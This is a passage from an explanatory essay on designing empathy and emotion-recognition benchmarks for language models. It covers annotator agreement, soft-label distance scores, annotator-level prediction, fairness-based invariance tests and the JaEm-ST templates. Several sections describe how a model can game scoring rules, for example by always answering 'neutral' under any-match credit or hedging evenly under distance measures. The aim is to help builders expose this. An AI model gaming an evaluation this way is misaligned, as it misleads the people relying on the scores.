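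Both statistics can be very low when one label dominates. If Ana and Ben each find emotion in 5 of 100 messages, but never in the same ones, they match on 90 messages and kappa is −0.05. James mentions Gwet's AC1, which is intended to be more stable in such cases and would be 0.89 here. For an empathy benchmark, kappa is more informative, since Ana and Ben never agreed on which messages contained emotion. A builder should publish the chosen statistic with a confidence interval, alongside the raw agreement and label frequencies.

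High agreement doesn't make the labels correct, as James also stresses. For example, telling annotators to mark every message containing "I'm fine" as neutral would raise agreement but make the labels worse.

### Careless labels and ambiguous texts

The pattern of disagreement helps to distinguish careless annotators from ambiguous messages. An annotator who often disagrees when all the others agree has probably rushed or misunderstood the instructions. If a message divides annotators who usually agree, it is more likely to be ambiguous.

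In their study of social media posts, Li and colleagues discarded any answer that combined "neutral" with an emotion, and removed annotators who often made this mistake. This simple check catches only obvious lapses. Carelessness can also produce agreement. James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, and hurried annotators may all react to the same exclamation mark.

A more thorough method is to ask annotators for their reasons. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called VariErr, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each of the 1,933 label-explanation pairs was valid. An emotion benchmark could do the same. If an annotator later rejects their own label, it was probably a mistake. If annotators accept a label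 they didn't choose, the text probably supports both readings.

*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) examines disagreement in four widely used datasets. MELD and EmoryNLP come from the sitcom *Friends*, DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, and IEMOCAP contains acted ones. Four new annotators each chose one emotion for each of 200 utterances per dataset, and the researchers counted the original label as a fifth vote. The average kappa between pairs was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. At least four of the five votes agreed in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral.

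A rough calculation suggests that carelessness alone can't explain this. Suppose every utterance had one clear emotion and each of five annotators independently mislabelled 10% of the utterances. At least four of the five votes would then be correct for 92% of utterances. To bring that figure down to 35%, each annotator would have to mislabel about 39%. However, the researchers made sure their samples covered every emotion, which probably gave rare emotions more weight than they have in the full datasets, so 35% is not a good estimate for those datasets as a whole.

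The researchers also tried to predict how much annotators agreed from features of each utterance, such as whether the speaker's intent was clear and whether the utterance contained emotional words. Their accuracy ranged from 0.58 on EmoryNLP to 0.84 on MELD. This is some evidence of real ambiguity, since random slips would not depend on the speaker's intent, but it is weak because they labelled these features for only 100 utterances per dataset and held out a quarter for testing. Oddly, unclear intent was typical of utterances with two or three matching votes, but not of those where all five votes differed, which should be the most ambiguous.

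### Credit for any answer that an annotator gave

When a text supports several readings, a benchmark can use any-match scoring, which counts an answer as correct if at least one annotator chose it. When Ben Khalifa and colleagues applied this to eight language models, accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. On EmoryNLP, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, whereas four models scored against that dataset's original labels had reached an F1, weighted by how common each emotion was, of only 0.31 to 0.39.

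The two sets of scores use different measures and samples, but some of the improvement must come from the rule's leniency. If five annotators give three different labels from a list of seven, a random guess earns credit 43% of the time. The rule also becomes more lenient with more annotators. If each annotator has a 2% chance of choosing a particular absurd label by mistake, that label earns credit on about 10% of items with five annotators and 87% with 100.

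A model can exploit any-match scoring by answering "neutral", which often earns credit because at least one annotator tends to choose it. Ben Khalifa and colleagues found that when the models agreed on an emotion, it was neutral or positive in 76% to 86% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the models regularly missed fear and disgust. A benchmark builder can expose this strategy by publishing the score for answering "neutral" every time and reporting results for each emotion separately. Requiring at least two annotators to have chosen an answer would also remove most of the credit for matching one annotator's mistake.

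Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose giving a language model judge the conversation and one emotion at a time, and having it decide whether that emotion is plausible. This can credit a good reading that a small group of annotators missed. The judges' agreement with the human labels varied widely, with kappas from 0.32 to 0.67. The judge may be right in some of these disagreements, since an emotion that five people didn't choose can still be plausible. That also makes the labels a poor test of the judge, and it would be better to ask people directly whether each disputed emotion is plausible.

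Even with a good judge, this approach treats a reading held by nine in ten annotators the same as a reading held by one in ten.

### Distance from the soft label

A soft label keeps those proportions. Suppose Daniel writes that he has handed back the keys to his late father's flat, after two years of driving there every weekend. Of ten annotators, five read sadness, three relief and two anger, so the soft label is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table scores four models that divide their answer among the same emotions:

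| Model | Sadness | Relief | Anger | Matches majority | Any-match | Manhattan distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Tie | Yes | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the model's shares and the annotators'. It ranges from 0 to 2. For model A it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, and for model B it is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.1. Majority scoring gives A and B the same score, although A assigns a share of zero to the emotions chosen by the half of the annotators who didn't read sadness.

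The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the annotators' distribution p and the model's distribution q with their average m:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For intensity ratings, a builder needs a measure that accounts for order, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If all the annotators rate Daniel's sadness at 3, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a model that answers 4 and 6 for a model that answers 9. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

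#### How many annotators a soft label needs

A soft label from a few annotators is only an estimate of what a larger group would say. Suppose readers in general divide 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over Daniel's message, and a model predicts exactly that. If the builder draws five readers at random, the model's expected Manhattan distance from their soft label is still 0.49. With 100 readers, it falls to about 0.11. The difference between models A and B is large enough to detect despite this noise when averaged over many items, but a small difference on a handful of items is weak evidence that one model is better.

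The same problem affects the scores in LeWiDi-2025, Leonardelli and colleagues' competition in predicting human disagreement. Its four English or multilingual datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions are paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. None used emotion labels, but irony and sarcasm also require readers to infer what a writer means. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The two tasks were to predict the soft label for each item and to predict each annotator's answer.

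On the irony dataset, which has about five annotators per item, the best system had an average Manhattan distance of 0.422, where 0 is a perfect match. Always predicting the most frequent distribution in the training data gave 0.518, and random predictions gave 0.687. On a yes-or-no item that divides the population 70 to 30, even a system that predicted that split exactly would be about 0.35 away, on average, from the answers of five annotators. The best system was therefore probably closer to the best achievable score than it appears from the 0.422 alone.

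#### Rewarding caution

Model D in the table shows how a model can exploit distance scores. It scores better than A on both measures by dividing its answer equally among the three emotions involved, which requires no insight into Daniel beyond identifying those emotions.

Some measures reward this hedging more than others. In a benchmark where annotators unanimously labelled half the messages sad and the other half relieved, a model that always answered 50–50 without reading would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31 on every item. A model that read each message, committed to one answer and was right 65% of the time would average 0.35, which is worse. Under the Manhattan distance, the model that read the messages would do better, averaging 0.7 against 1.0.

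Inoshita and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They took 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, where people rate texts from 1 to 5 on how pleasant, exciting and dominant they seem. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) answered each item 40 times, ten times at each of four randomness settings. The researchers then compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of human labels. All four models are small, so stronger ones might do better.

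On GoEmotions, Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence, 0.453, compared with 0.558 to 0.587 for the other models. Inoshita and colleagues attribute this to caution, since it chose "neutral" more often than people did and so avoided large errors. On EmoBank it again had the smallest average error, 0.412 points, because its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. But its pleasantness ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human ratings, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini was better at telling which sentences were more pleasant, but a leaderboard based on average error would have ranked it below Qwen3-8B.

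To see whether the models were uncertain about the same texts as people, the researchers also compared entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as answers spread out. The correlation between human and model entropy was only 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model trained on GoEmotions labels, had a correlation of 0.47 and a much lower divergence, at 0.299. These figures may overstate RoBERTa's advantage if some of the 2,000 comments were in its training data.

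Many of the four models' errors were on texts that people found clear, so a large divergence isn't always a failure to capture disagreement. On comments where all the annotators agreed, the models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. They did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude, and much worse on those that depend on context, such as realization. A builder should report scores separately for texts with high and low agreement, and include the correlation of entropies to distinguish a model that is equally uncertain about every text from one that is more uncertain where annotators disagree.

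Developers can also train a model directly on the distance. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, rewarded a model for matching the soft label and gave extra weight to items with more disagreement. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 annotators per item, training on majority labels raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 but moved the model's distribution further from the annotators'. Training on soft labels raised accuracy to 0.77 and cut the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, from 0.375 to 0.181. On emotional speech, though, training on majority labels improved both accuracy and distance. When a model has been trained on a distance, a good score on that same distance may partly reflect its training on labels from similar annotators.

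### Predicting each annotator's answer

A model can match a soft label exactly and still be wrong about every annotator. For Daniel's message, it could predict relief and anger for the five people who chose sadness, and sadness for the other five. The overall proportions would still match, so the Manhattan distance would be 0. Annotator-level scoring catches this error by comparing the model's prediction for each person with that person's answer.

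In LeWiDi-2025, success at this depended heavily on the dataset. The paraphrase and inference datasets each had the same four annotators throughout, each of whom provided hundreds of training labels. The best system had an error rate of 0.124 on the inference data, compared with 0.345 for always predicting the most frequent label. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, and the best error rate was 0.289, compared with 0.316 for the same baseline. Only the winning team did significantly better than that baseline.

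*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won both tasks overall. It gives a language model as many of an annotator's past answers as fit in the prompt, typically 16 to 35, and asks it to predict the next one. These past answers were much more informative than the annotator's age and gender. Cutting them to a single example raised the average error on sarcasm ratings from 0.156 to 0.185 of the scale's range, while removing age and gender left it at 0.156.

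This kind of scoring can reward a model for learning an annotator's habits without using the texts. If an annotator marks 80% of messages as neutral, a model that always predicts "neutral" will be 80% accurate for that person. A fair baseline is therefore to always predict each annotator's most frequent answer. Benchmark builders can also report accuracy on the items where the annotator gave a different answer. If the annotators wrote explanations, the model must not be given them for the test items, since they often reveal the answer. Builders should remove careless annotators before scoring, or the model will get credit for predicting their careless answers.

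Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in their test data also appeared in the training data, so their results don't show whether a system could predict how an unfamiliar person would interpret a text. A chatbot has to do this whenever someone new begins a conversation.

The final scores also depended on how teams tailored their answers to the measure. For the ordered ratings, Sorensen and Choi submitted the median of the model's predicted distribution, because the median minimises the expected absolute error. For the soft labels, they tried several ways of combining predictions and, for each dataset, kept the one that scored best on practice data. These tactics are sensible in a competition, but they can cause two systems with equally good predictions to rank differently. Benchmark builders should therefore convert raw predictions to final answers in the same way for every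 model.

### Scoring a reply against the model's own reading

The rules so far are for scoring a model's interpretation of a feeling. When the model also writes a reply, a single score can confuse a bad interpretation with a bad reply. If a model interprets Daniel's feeling as relief and replies warmly about his free weekends, a rater who reads sadness will find the reply callous, even though it suits that interpretation.

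Psychologists face the same difficulty with people. In *Are we really measuring empathy?*, Coll, Viding and colleagues (2017) proposed measuring the ability to identify another person's emotion separately from affect sharing, the degree to which identifying that emotion produces a corresponding state in oneself. On this approach, someone who mistakes grief for anger and then feels angry has shared the emotion they identified.

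The distinction can change conclusions about who lacks empathy. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* describes an experiment that separately scored how closely participants' own state matched another person's state and how closely it matched the state they attributed to that person. After the researchers adjusted for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, autistic participants showed no deficit in affect sharing, although they had some difficulty inferring what others felt.

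Formánek and Sotolář based their definition of affective empathy on Coll and colleagues' approach and, like them, judge whether a reply is appropriate against the model's own reading. To score a reply this way, the builder asks the model what Daniel feels, asks it for a reply, and has raters score how well the reply suits the stated feeling. A model that identifies sadness and offers comfort can then be compared fairly with one that identifies relief and acknowledges it.

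Their experiment did not fully test the idea. They put the multiple-choice question about understanding and the request for a reply in separate prompts, so the reply need not have followed from the chosen reading. They measured affect by how closely the reply's emotional tone matched the conversation's. A closer test would ask for the reading and then the reply in one conversation, so that the model can't invent a reading to justify its reply. Stating a reading might itself improve the reply, so the builder should also collect replies without that step.

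A model can get a perfect score under this rule by being consistently wrong. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses* uses a similar score in a study of people and their partners, taking minus the absolute difference between a participant's rating of their own experience and their rating of their partner's. Someone who rates both at 1 on a seven-point pain scale gets the best possible score of 0, even if the partner was in agony. Similarly, a model could get a perfect score by deciding that Daniel is overjoyed at his father's death and congratulating him.

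Benchmark builders can fix this by checking that a model's reading is plausible before they score its reply. Suppose a builder requires at least 10% of annotators to share the reading. A model that reads relief passes because 30% of annotators also chose relief, and its reply earns credit if it suits relief. The model that reads joy falls below the threshold, so its reply earns nothing, however well it suits joy. With only ten annotators, one person's mistake would be enough to meet the threshold, so a builder may prefer to have people judge directly whether each stated reading is plausible.

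Vague readings are harder to handle. A model that always answers "mixed feelings" will rarely give an implausible reading, and almost any gentle reply will fit that reading. The builder can require the model to name particular emotions and their causes, and should report the plausibility of its readings separately from the fit of its replies. Multiplying the two into one score would bring back the confusion the method is meant to remove.

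### Readers' guesses and the experiencer's feelings

A soft label of 0.3 for relief means that three of the ten readers chose relief. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that Daniel felt relieved. He may have felt both relief and sadness, in which case most of the readers found part of the answer. He may also have felt guilt, which none of them mentioned.

Adding annotators doesn't solve this problem, because they all see the same message and lack the same facts, so their errors are not independent. If Daniel left out a quarrel with his father, a thousand annotators would produce a very precise soft label and still miss the guilt. In the customer-service conversations that Labat and colleagues studied, alpha between outside annotators and the participants' own reports averaged only 0.21.

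Some datasets measure the reader's emotions instead of the experiencer's. In their EmoBank test, Inoshita and colleagues followed the dataset's original procedure and asked models to rate how a text makes its reader feel. A model could match those ratings perfectly without being able to identify the writer's emotions, since a boastful message may please its author and annoy its readers.

A benchmark builder can collect writers' self-reports for part of the benchmark to test whether the share of annotators choosing a label works as a probability. For example, about 30% of annotators might choose relief for each of 200 messages. If around 60 of the writers report relief, the shares are a reasonable guide for messages of that kind. If only 20 do, the annotators see relief too often, and a model that matches them will make the same mistake. The sarcasm dataset in LeWiDi-2025 is suited to this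 check because both the people who wrote the replies and outside observers rated how sarcastic they were.

Soft labels can also conflict with invariance. Suppose 20% of annotators see envy in Maya when the template describes her as Catholic, and 40% do when it describes her as Muslim, with nothing else changed. A model that reproduces both figures has a distance of zero from each soft label. But it would fail a test of invariance unless the difference is justified, because it has copied the annotators' different treatment of Maya based on her religion.

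## Deciding which situations are similar enough to compare

A model that rates Maya as more envious when she is Muslim than when she is Catholic fails an invariance test only if the two situations count as similar. Formánek and Sotolář count two items as similar if they come from the same template. This rule is strict, and a benchmark builder could choose a looser one. The table compares four rules and gives an example item for each to compare with the story of Maya's dinner.

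| Rule for similarity | Example | What a different answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same text with an attribute swapped | "Maya, who is Muslim" becomes "Maya, who is Catholic" | The model's answer depends on her religion |
| Paraphrase | "Her friend got the job" becomes "The job went to her friend" | The model is sensitive to wording |
| Different event, same cause of emotion | A runner loses the last place on a team to her training partner, then buys her a drink | The model misses the shared cause, or the events differ in some way that matters |
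| Stories that people rate as emotionally alike | A woman who longs for a child throws a baby shower for her sister | The model disagrees with the people who rated the stories, and either side may be wrong |

A failure is harder to interpret further down the table because more has changed between the two items. Paraphrases are useful mainly as a control. If a model changes its answer for 10 of 100 religion swaps but also for 9 of 100 paraphrases, its answers may just be unstable.

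Even a paraphrase requires judgement, since changing "insists on paying" to "pays" removes a clue about Maya's feelings. In *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2023) chose not to paraphrase the psychological questionnaires they gave to models, because psychologists had validated the exact wording.

### Two ideas from research on fairness

The standard of treating similar situations alike resembles two formal definitions of fairness written for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

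#### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. Their definition starts from a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. The system M assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome, and it is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

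D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One option for D is half the Manhattan distance. Suppose a model gives these answers for the two versions of Maya:

| | Happy for her friend | Envious | Hurt | Relieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Maya | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Muslim Maya | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The Manhattan distance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, so D is 0.15. The definition doesn't determine the right value of d. If the builder decides that the two situations are the same for this purpose, d is 0 and the model fails, but if the builder thinks religion could reasonably make a small difference and sets d at 0.20, the model passes.

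Dwork and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the similarity measure "expresses ground truth" and that, where the truth is unavailable, it may reflect the best approximation society can agree on. They imagine a regulator imposing the measure or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with the public free to criticise it. This is awkward for an empathy benchmark, because the builder turned to invariance when the ground truth about feelings was in doubt, and the formal version of invariance still needs a ground truth about similarity.

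#### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with the same person in a world where their protected attribute had been different. A prediction Ŷ is fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. A is the protected attribute, X is everything else known about the person, and U is the set of background factors that nobody observes. The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting the consequences follow. To check the equation, one first infers U from what is known about the person, then changes A, and finally recalculates everything that A influences, including the prediction.

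In one of their examples, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they drive no more aggressively. Suppose a person's liking for red cars equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to the group. A group member with an aggressiveness of 2 then has a liking of 3, but would have a liking of 2 if they were not in the group.

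The table compares two ways to set this person's price. One uses the person's liking for red cars and ignores race. The other first subtracts the group's extra point, which recovers the person's aggressiveness.

| Price based on | Actual person | Same person, had they been outside the group | Only the group label on the form changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for red cars | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Liking minus the group's extra point | 2 | 2 | 3 |

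Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the first rule is unfair because the person would have paid less outside the group, and the second rule is fair. But changing only the label on the form reverses both results, because it leaves the liking for red cars at 3 when it should have fallen to 2.

#### Why swapping words is only an approximation

An identity-swapped pair is like the last column of that table, because the rest of Maya's story stays the same even where a different religion would have changed it. If a Catholic Maya orders champagne at the dinner, a Muslim Maya might well have ordered something else, but after a word swap she still orders champagne. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that, for data in general, a true counterfactual also includes the changes that follow from changing the attribute. In an example from *A Proof System with Causal Labels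 (Part II)* (2025), prejudice limits women's job opportunities, so the female counterpart of a male loan applicant would probably have a different income.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, defined a version of the idea for word swaps. It requires that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f is the model's score, x is the original text, x′ is the text with an identity term replaced, and ε is the largest difference allowed. They describe this as more limited than full counterfactual fairness. For example, turning "Christians go to church" into a natural sentence about Jews means changing "church" as well as "Christians".

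Replacing only a word in the text also has advantages. Many social scientists regard race as socially constructed, and it is unclear what it would mean to change someone's race and everything connected with it while keeping them the same person. A word swap avoids that question. A full counterfactual would also require a causal model of how Maya's religion affects the rest of her life, which nobody can check because she is fictional. A word swap can show whether the model being tested responds to the mention of a religion, but not how it would treat Maya if she had grown up in another one.

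### Are judgements of similarity any less subjective?

The main objection to invariance is that similarity may be as open to dispute as emotion. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out that individual fairness depends on an agreed measure of similarity, and that defining one seems to require solving a hard fairness problem first. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "essentially contested", meaning that it has several legitimate interpretations, which depend on context and can conflict.

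*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes building the similarity measure from the judgements of a fair-minded human arbiter. The measure then depends on who the arbiter is, just as an expert answer key depends on who sits on the panel. If people disagree about which situations are alike as much as they disagree about Maya's feelings, an invariance standard only replaces one subjective judgement with another. The evidence suggests that this level of disagreement is largely present for whole stories, and much less so for minimal word swaps.

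#### Stories that people rate as alike

In *Can Machines Resonate with Humans?*, Manzoor, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied judgements of empathic similarity, which is how much the narrators of two stories would empathise with one another. They had eight people rate ten story pairs from an existing English dataset, scoring each pair from 1 to 4 for the similarity of its events, emotions, morals and overall empathy. Six raters were native Urdu speakers and two were native Chinese speakers, all proficient in English. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for ratings based on summaries of the stories.

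| Group | Event | Emotion | Moral | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Four Urdu-speaking colleagues | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Two Chinese-speaking friends | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Two Urdu-speaking sisters | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The group as a whole agreed moderately about events and hardly at all about emotions or empathy. Reading the full stories raised alpha for events slightly, to 0.40, but lowered it for empathy to 0.03, so missing detail in the summaries doesn't explain the disagreement.

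Manzoor and colleagues conclude that people who are closer to each other agree more about subtle aspects of a story. The sisters fit this pattern, but the two friends agreed about empathy less than would be expected by chance. With two people in each of these groups and only ten pairs of stories, the difference could easily be random.

For a second test, Manzoor and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 pairs of stories in Urdu, using the Latin alphabet, and told it to vary how similar the paired stories were. Four native speakers rated them. Alpha was 0.21 for events, 0.32 for emotion and 0.39 for empathy, so empathy went from one of the most disputed aspects to the least. Manzoor and colleagues say that subjectivity appears to be independent of cultural background. However, the language, the raters and the source of the stories all changed between the two tests, so the comparison can't isolate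 the effect of culture. Agreement may have been higher because GPT-4o wrote some pairs to be obviously alike and others to be obviously different.

People may find it easier to compare stories than to rate them on a scale. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) had 12 people read three plot summaries and decide which of the other two was more similar to the first. In an example from the instructions, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds and returns it. In one candidate story, Brian loses his backpack and finds it himself after an hour. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds and returns it. The instructions give the ring story as the correct answer.

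Alpha was still only 0.33, and two teams that judged some of the items again reported 0.31 and 0.32. Agreement on ordinary stories is probably higher, because Hatzel and colleagues kept only items on which two language models had disagreed. The task was also about plot, not emotion. Even so, alpha is no higher here than in many studies of emotion labels, so a benchmark builder gains little by replacing disputed labels with a vote on which stories are alike.

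The order of the stories also affects these judgements. Participants in Hatzel and colleagues' study chose the first candidate about 58% of the time. Manzoor and colleagues found that language models' similarity scores changed when the two stories were swapped, although the order should make no difference. They averaged the scores from both orders, and benchmark builders who use a model to judge similarity should do the same.

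#### Different events with the same cause of emotion

A benchmark builder can group situations by what psychologists already know about the causes of emotion, instead of relying on votes. For *EmotionBench*, Huang and colleagues collected 428 situations from 18 psychology papers and sorted them into 36 factors, each a cause of one of eight negative emotions. One factor for anger is dealing with opinionated people, and one for guilt is breaking promises.

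Each model filled in a questionnaire about its current mood, was asked to imagine itself in a situation, and then filled in the questionnaire again. The researchers collected 1,266 responses from people who followed the same procedure. On a scale from 10 to 50, people's scores for negative feelings rose by an average of 10.4 points and GPT-4's rose by 22.2.

Huang and colleagues also reported that models could not connect similar situations, based on a separate test of one model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked it to imagine, for example, that classmates flatly contradicted it, and then to rate statements such as "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person." They expected its agreement to rise, because both situations involve anger. They used a different questionnaire for each of the eight emotions, and only the depression scores changed significantly.

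That is weak evidence that models fail to connect situations. The statement about hitting people describes a lasting tendency, so someone who has just had an argument has little reason to answer it differently. The human participants filled in only the mood questionnaire, so nobody knows whether their answers to these statements would have changed. The test also measured the feelings a model reports for itself, whereas an empathy benchmark measures how well it understands someone else.

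Newer research points to the opposite fault. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) uses 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, and its current version covers eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study asked the models and 72 people in the United States to imagine being in a scenario and feeling a named emotion, then rate the experience on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it took.

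All eight models rated different scenarios for the same emotion as more alike than people did, and scenarios for different emotions as further apart. A simple classifier could identify the emotion from a model's ratings with an F1 of 0.63 to 0.80, compared with 0.26 from people's ratings. Noise could explain part of this gap, since each human rating averaged only about four people's answers, but the researchers report that their results held when they controlled for it. The models also remained more uniform than people when the prompt did not name the emotion.

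There is also evidence of such connections inside models. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that models' internal representations of emotion have a structure that carries over to eight datasets in five languages.

Strong invariance across different events can be a bad sign. Someone who forgot a birthday and someone who caused a car crash may both feel guilty, but they differ in what they did and what they may need to hear. A model that treats both the same way would pass an invariance test by ignoring these differences. Benchmark builders who compare different events should measure how much people's answers vary between them, and suspect models whose answers vary much less, as well as those whose answers vary much more.

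#### Minimal word swaps

The best reply to the objection is that judging a minimal swap is much simpler than labelling an emotion, because readers only have to decide whether the changed attribute is relevant. Two readers who disagree about whether Maya is happy or hurt can still agree that her religion shouldn't affect the answer.

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) changed the group mentioned in online comments, for instance from Christian to Muslim or from male to female. They then asked workers whether a content moderation system should treat the two versions alike. Nine workers judged each of the 240 pairs made by replacing words. They answered yes 85.9% of the time, and the majority answer was yes for 97.5% of the pairs.

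These figures show that people accept most swaps, but not that they agree on which ones to reject. If every worker had a 14% chance of objecting to any pair, regardless of its content, we would still expect the majority to approve all but about one of the 240 pairs. Kappa would be about 0, because the objections would follow no pattern. The majority actually rejected six pairs, so a few probably had a real problem.

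Some mismatches are easy to see. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first uses the group's name as an insult. Dorner and colleagues' workers often rejected a pair that changed "boys" to "Hindus" in "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?", which can make the question sound mocking.

Other cases are less obvious, and one person's approval is not enough to settle them. Dorner and colleagues took 500 pairs that one worker had approved but a classifier trained on such judgements was unsure about, and collected two more opinions on each. A majority of the three workers rejected 47% of the pairs.

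Whether two situations count as similar also depends on the task. Dorner and colleagues point out that two biographies that differ only in gender may count as similar in a professional context but not in online dating. Their results are about whether a comment is toxic, and they warn that people may agree less about other tasks. Empathy may well be one of them, because identity can affect what an event means to someone.

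The objection therefore still applies to word swaps, but it is weaker there. According to *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), a principle of consistency is empty without a substantive view of what makes cases similar. In Maya's case, the view is that religion doesn't affect how it feels to lose a promotion to a friend. Most people would probably accept this, but fewer would accept the same claim about a story set at a funeral.

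A benchmark builder can check whether two situations are similar enough to compare by showing the pair to several people before testing any model, and asking them whether a reader should attribute the same feelings to the person in both versions. Pairs that nearly everyone accepts can go into the main test, and disputed pairs into a separate set. The people asked should include members of any group the pair mentions, because a majority without the relevant experience can be wrong.

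## Writing templates and inserting protected attributes

Once a builder has decided which situations count as alike, someone has to write them. JaEm-ST, a template-based test that Formánek and Sotolář presented at a 2024 conference on Slavonic language processing, is a good case to study because its one published example contains many of the difficulties that template writers will face.

### Jane compliments the pasta

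A JaEm-ST template starts from a causal tuple, a short chain of causes that explains the experiencer's present state. In the published example, Jane is talking to her yoga instructor, Carl. She adores her parrot, and a gift for the parrot has made her happy. Her happiness has made her less critical of food she dislikes, so she complimented the cook. The model never receives this chain, which Formánek and Sotolář use to write the story and decide which answer earns credit.

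The template has four parts:

| Part | In Jane's template |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose the reply that shows the deepest understanding of Jane's situation, which need not be the most empathetic one |
| Context | Jane's background, with blanks for her attributes, and the fact that she rarely praises other people's food |
| Conversation | Jane tells Carl that she complimented food she didn't like and thinks she has lost her integrity |
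| Answers | Five replies that Carl could give |

Reply A explains that the gift made Jane so happy that she complimented the chef anyway. It gets the credit because it is closest to the causal tuple, but a reader could dispute this. Reply B also mentions the parrot, among other possible causes. Reply D addresses the worry Jane just expressed by telling her that her integrity isn't lost, while reply E tells her not to be silly.

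This format tests understanding. To test affect and response, Formánek and Sotolář leave out the instruction and the answers and have the model write Carl's next line.

#### Filling the blanks

The blanks cover seven dimensions: race, education, religion, age, socio-economic status, sexuality and pronouns. Choosing one value from each gives a combination a = (a₁, …, a₇), and the procedure fill(t, a) inserts that combination into template t. The whole test set is

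D = { fill(t, a) : t ∈ T, a ∈ A }

where T is the set of templates and A the set of combinations. With only five values per dimension, there would be 5⁷ = 78,125 fillings of each template. Formánek and Sotolář therefore used every combination of sexuality and pronouns four times and drew the other five attributes at random. They report 243 fillings of each of two templates. That number isn't divisible by four, so the actual sampling must have differed a little from this description.

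If the background attributes are drawn at random for each filling, one in which Jane is a lesbian and one in which she is straight may also differ in race, age, religion and education, so they don't form an identity-swapped pair. These differences even out over many fillings, but with four draws per combination, one group could easily get three Janes with doctorates. A builder can avoid this by drawing the five background attributes once and reusing that draw for every value of the attribute under test.

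### What the first experiment found

Formánek and Sotolář tested Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-gemma, two small models that are now well behind the best models. The table gives the average scores over the 243 fillings of each template.

| Score | Llama, other story | Llama, Jane | Zephyr, other story | Zephyr, Jane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: share of correct choices | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
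| Affect: gap in pleasantness (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Affect: gap in arousal | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Affect: gap in dominance | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Response: conveys understanding (0 to 2) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
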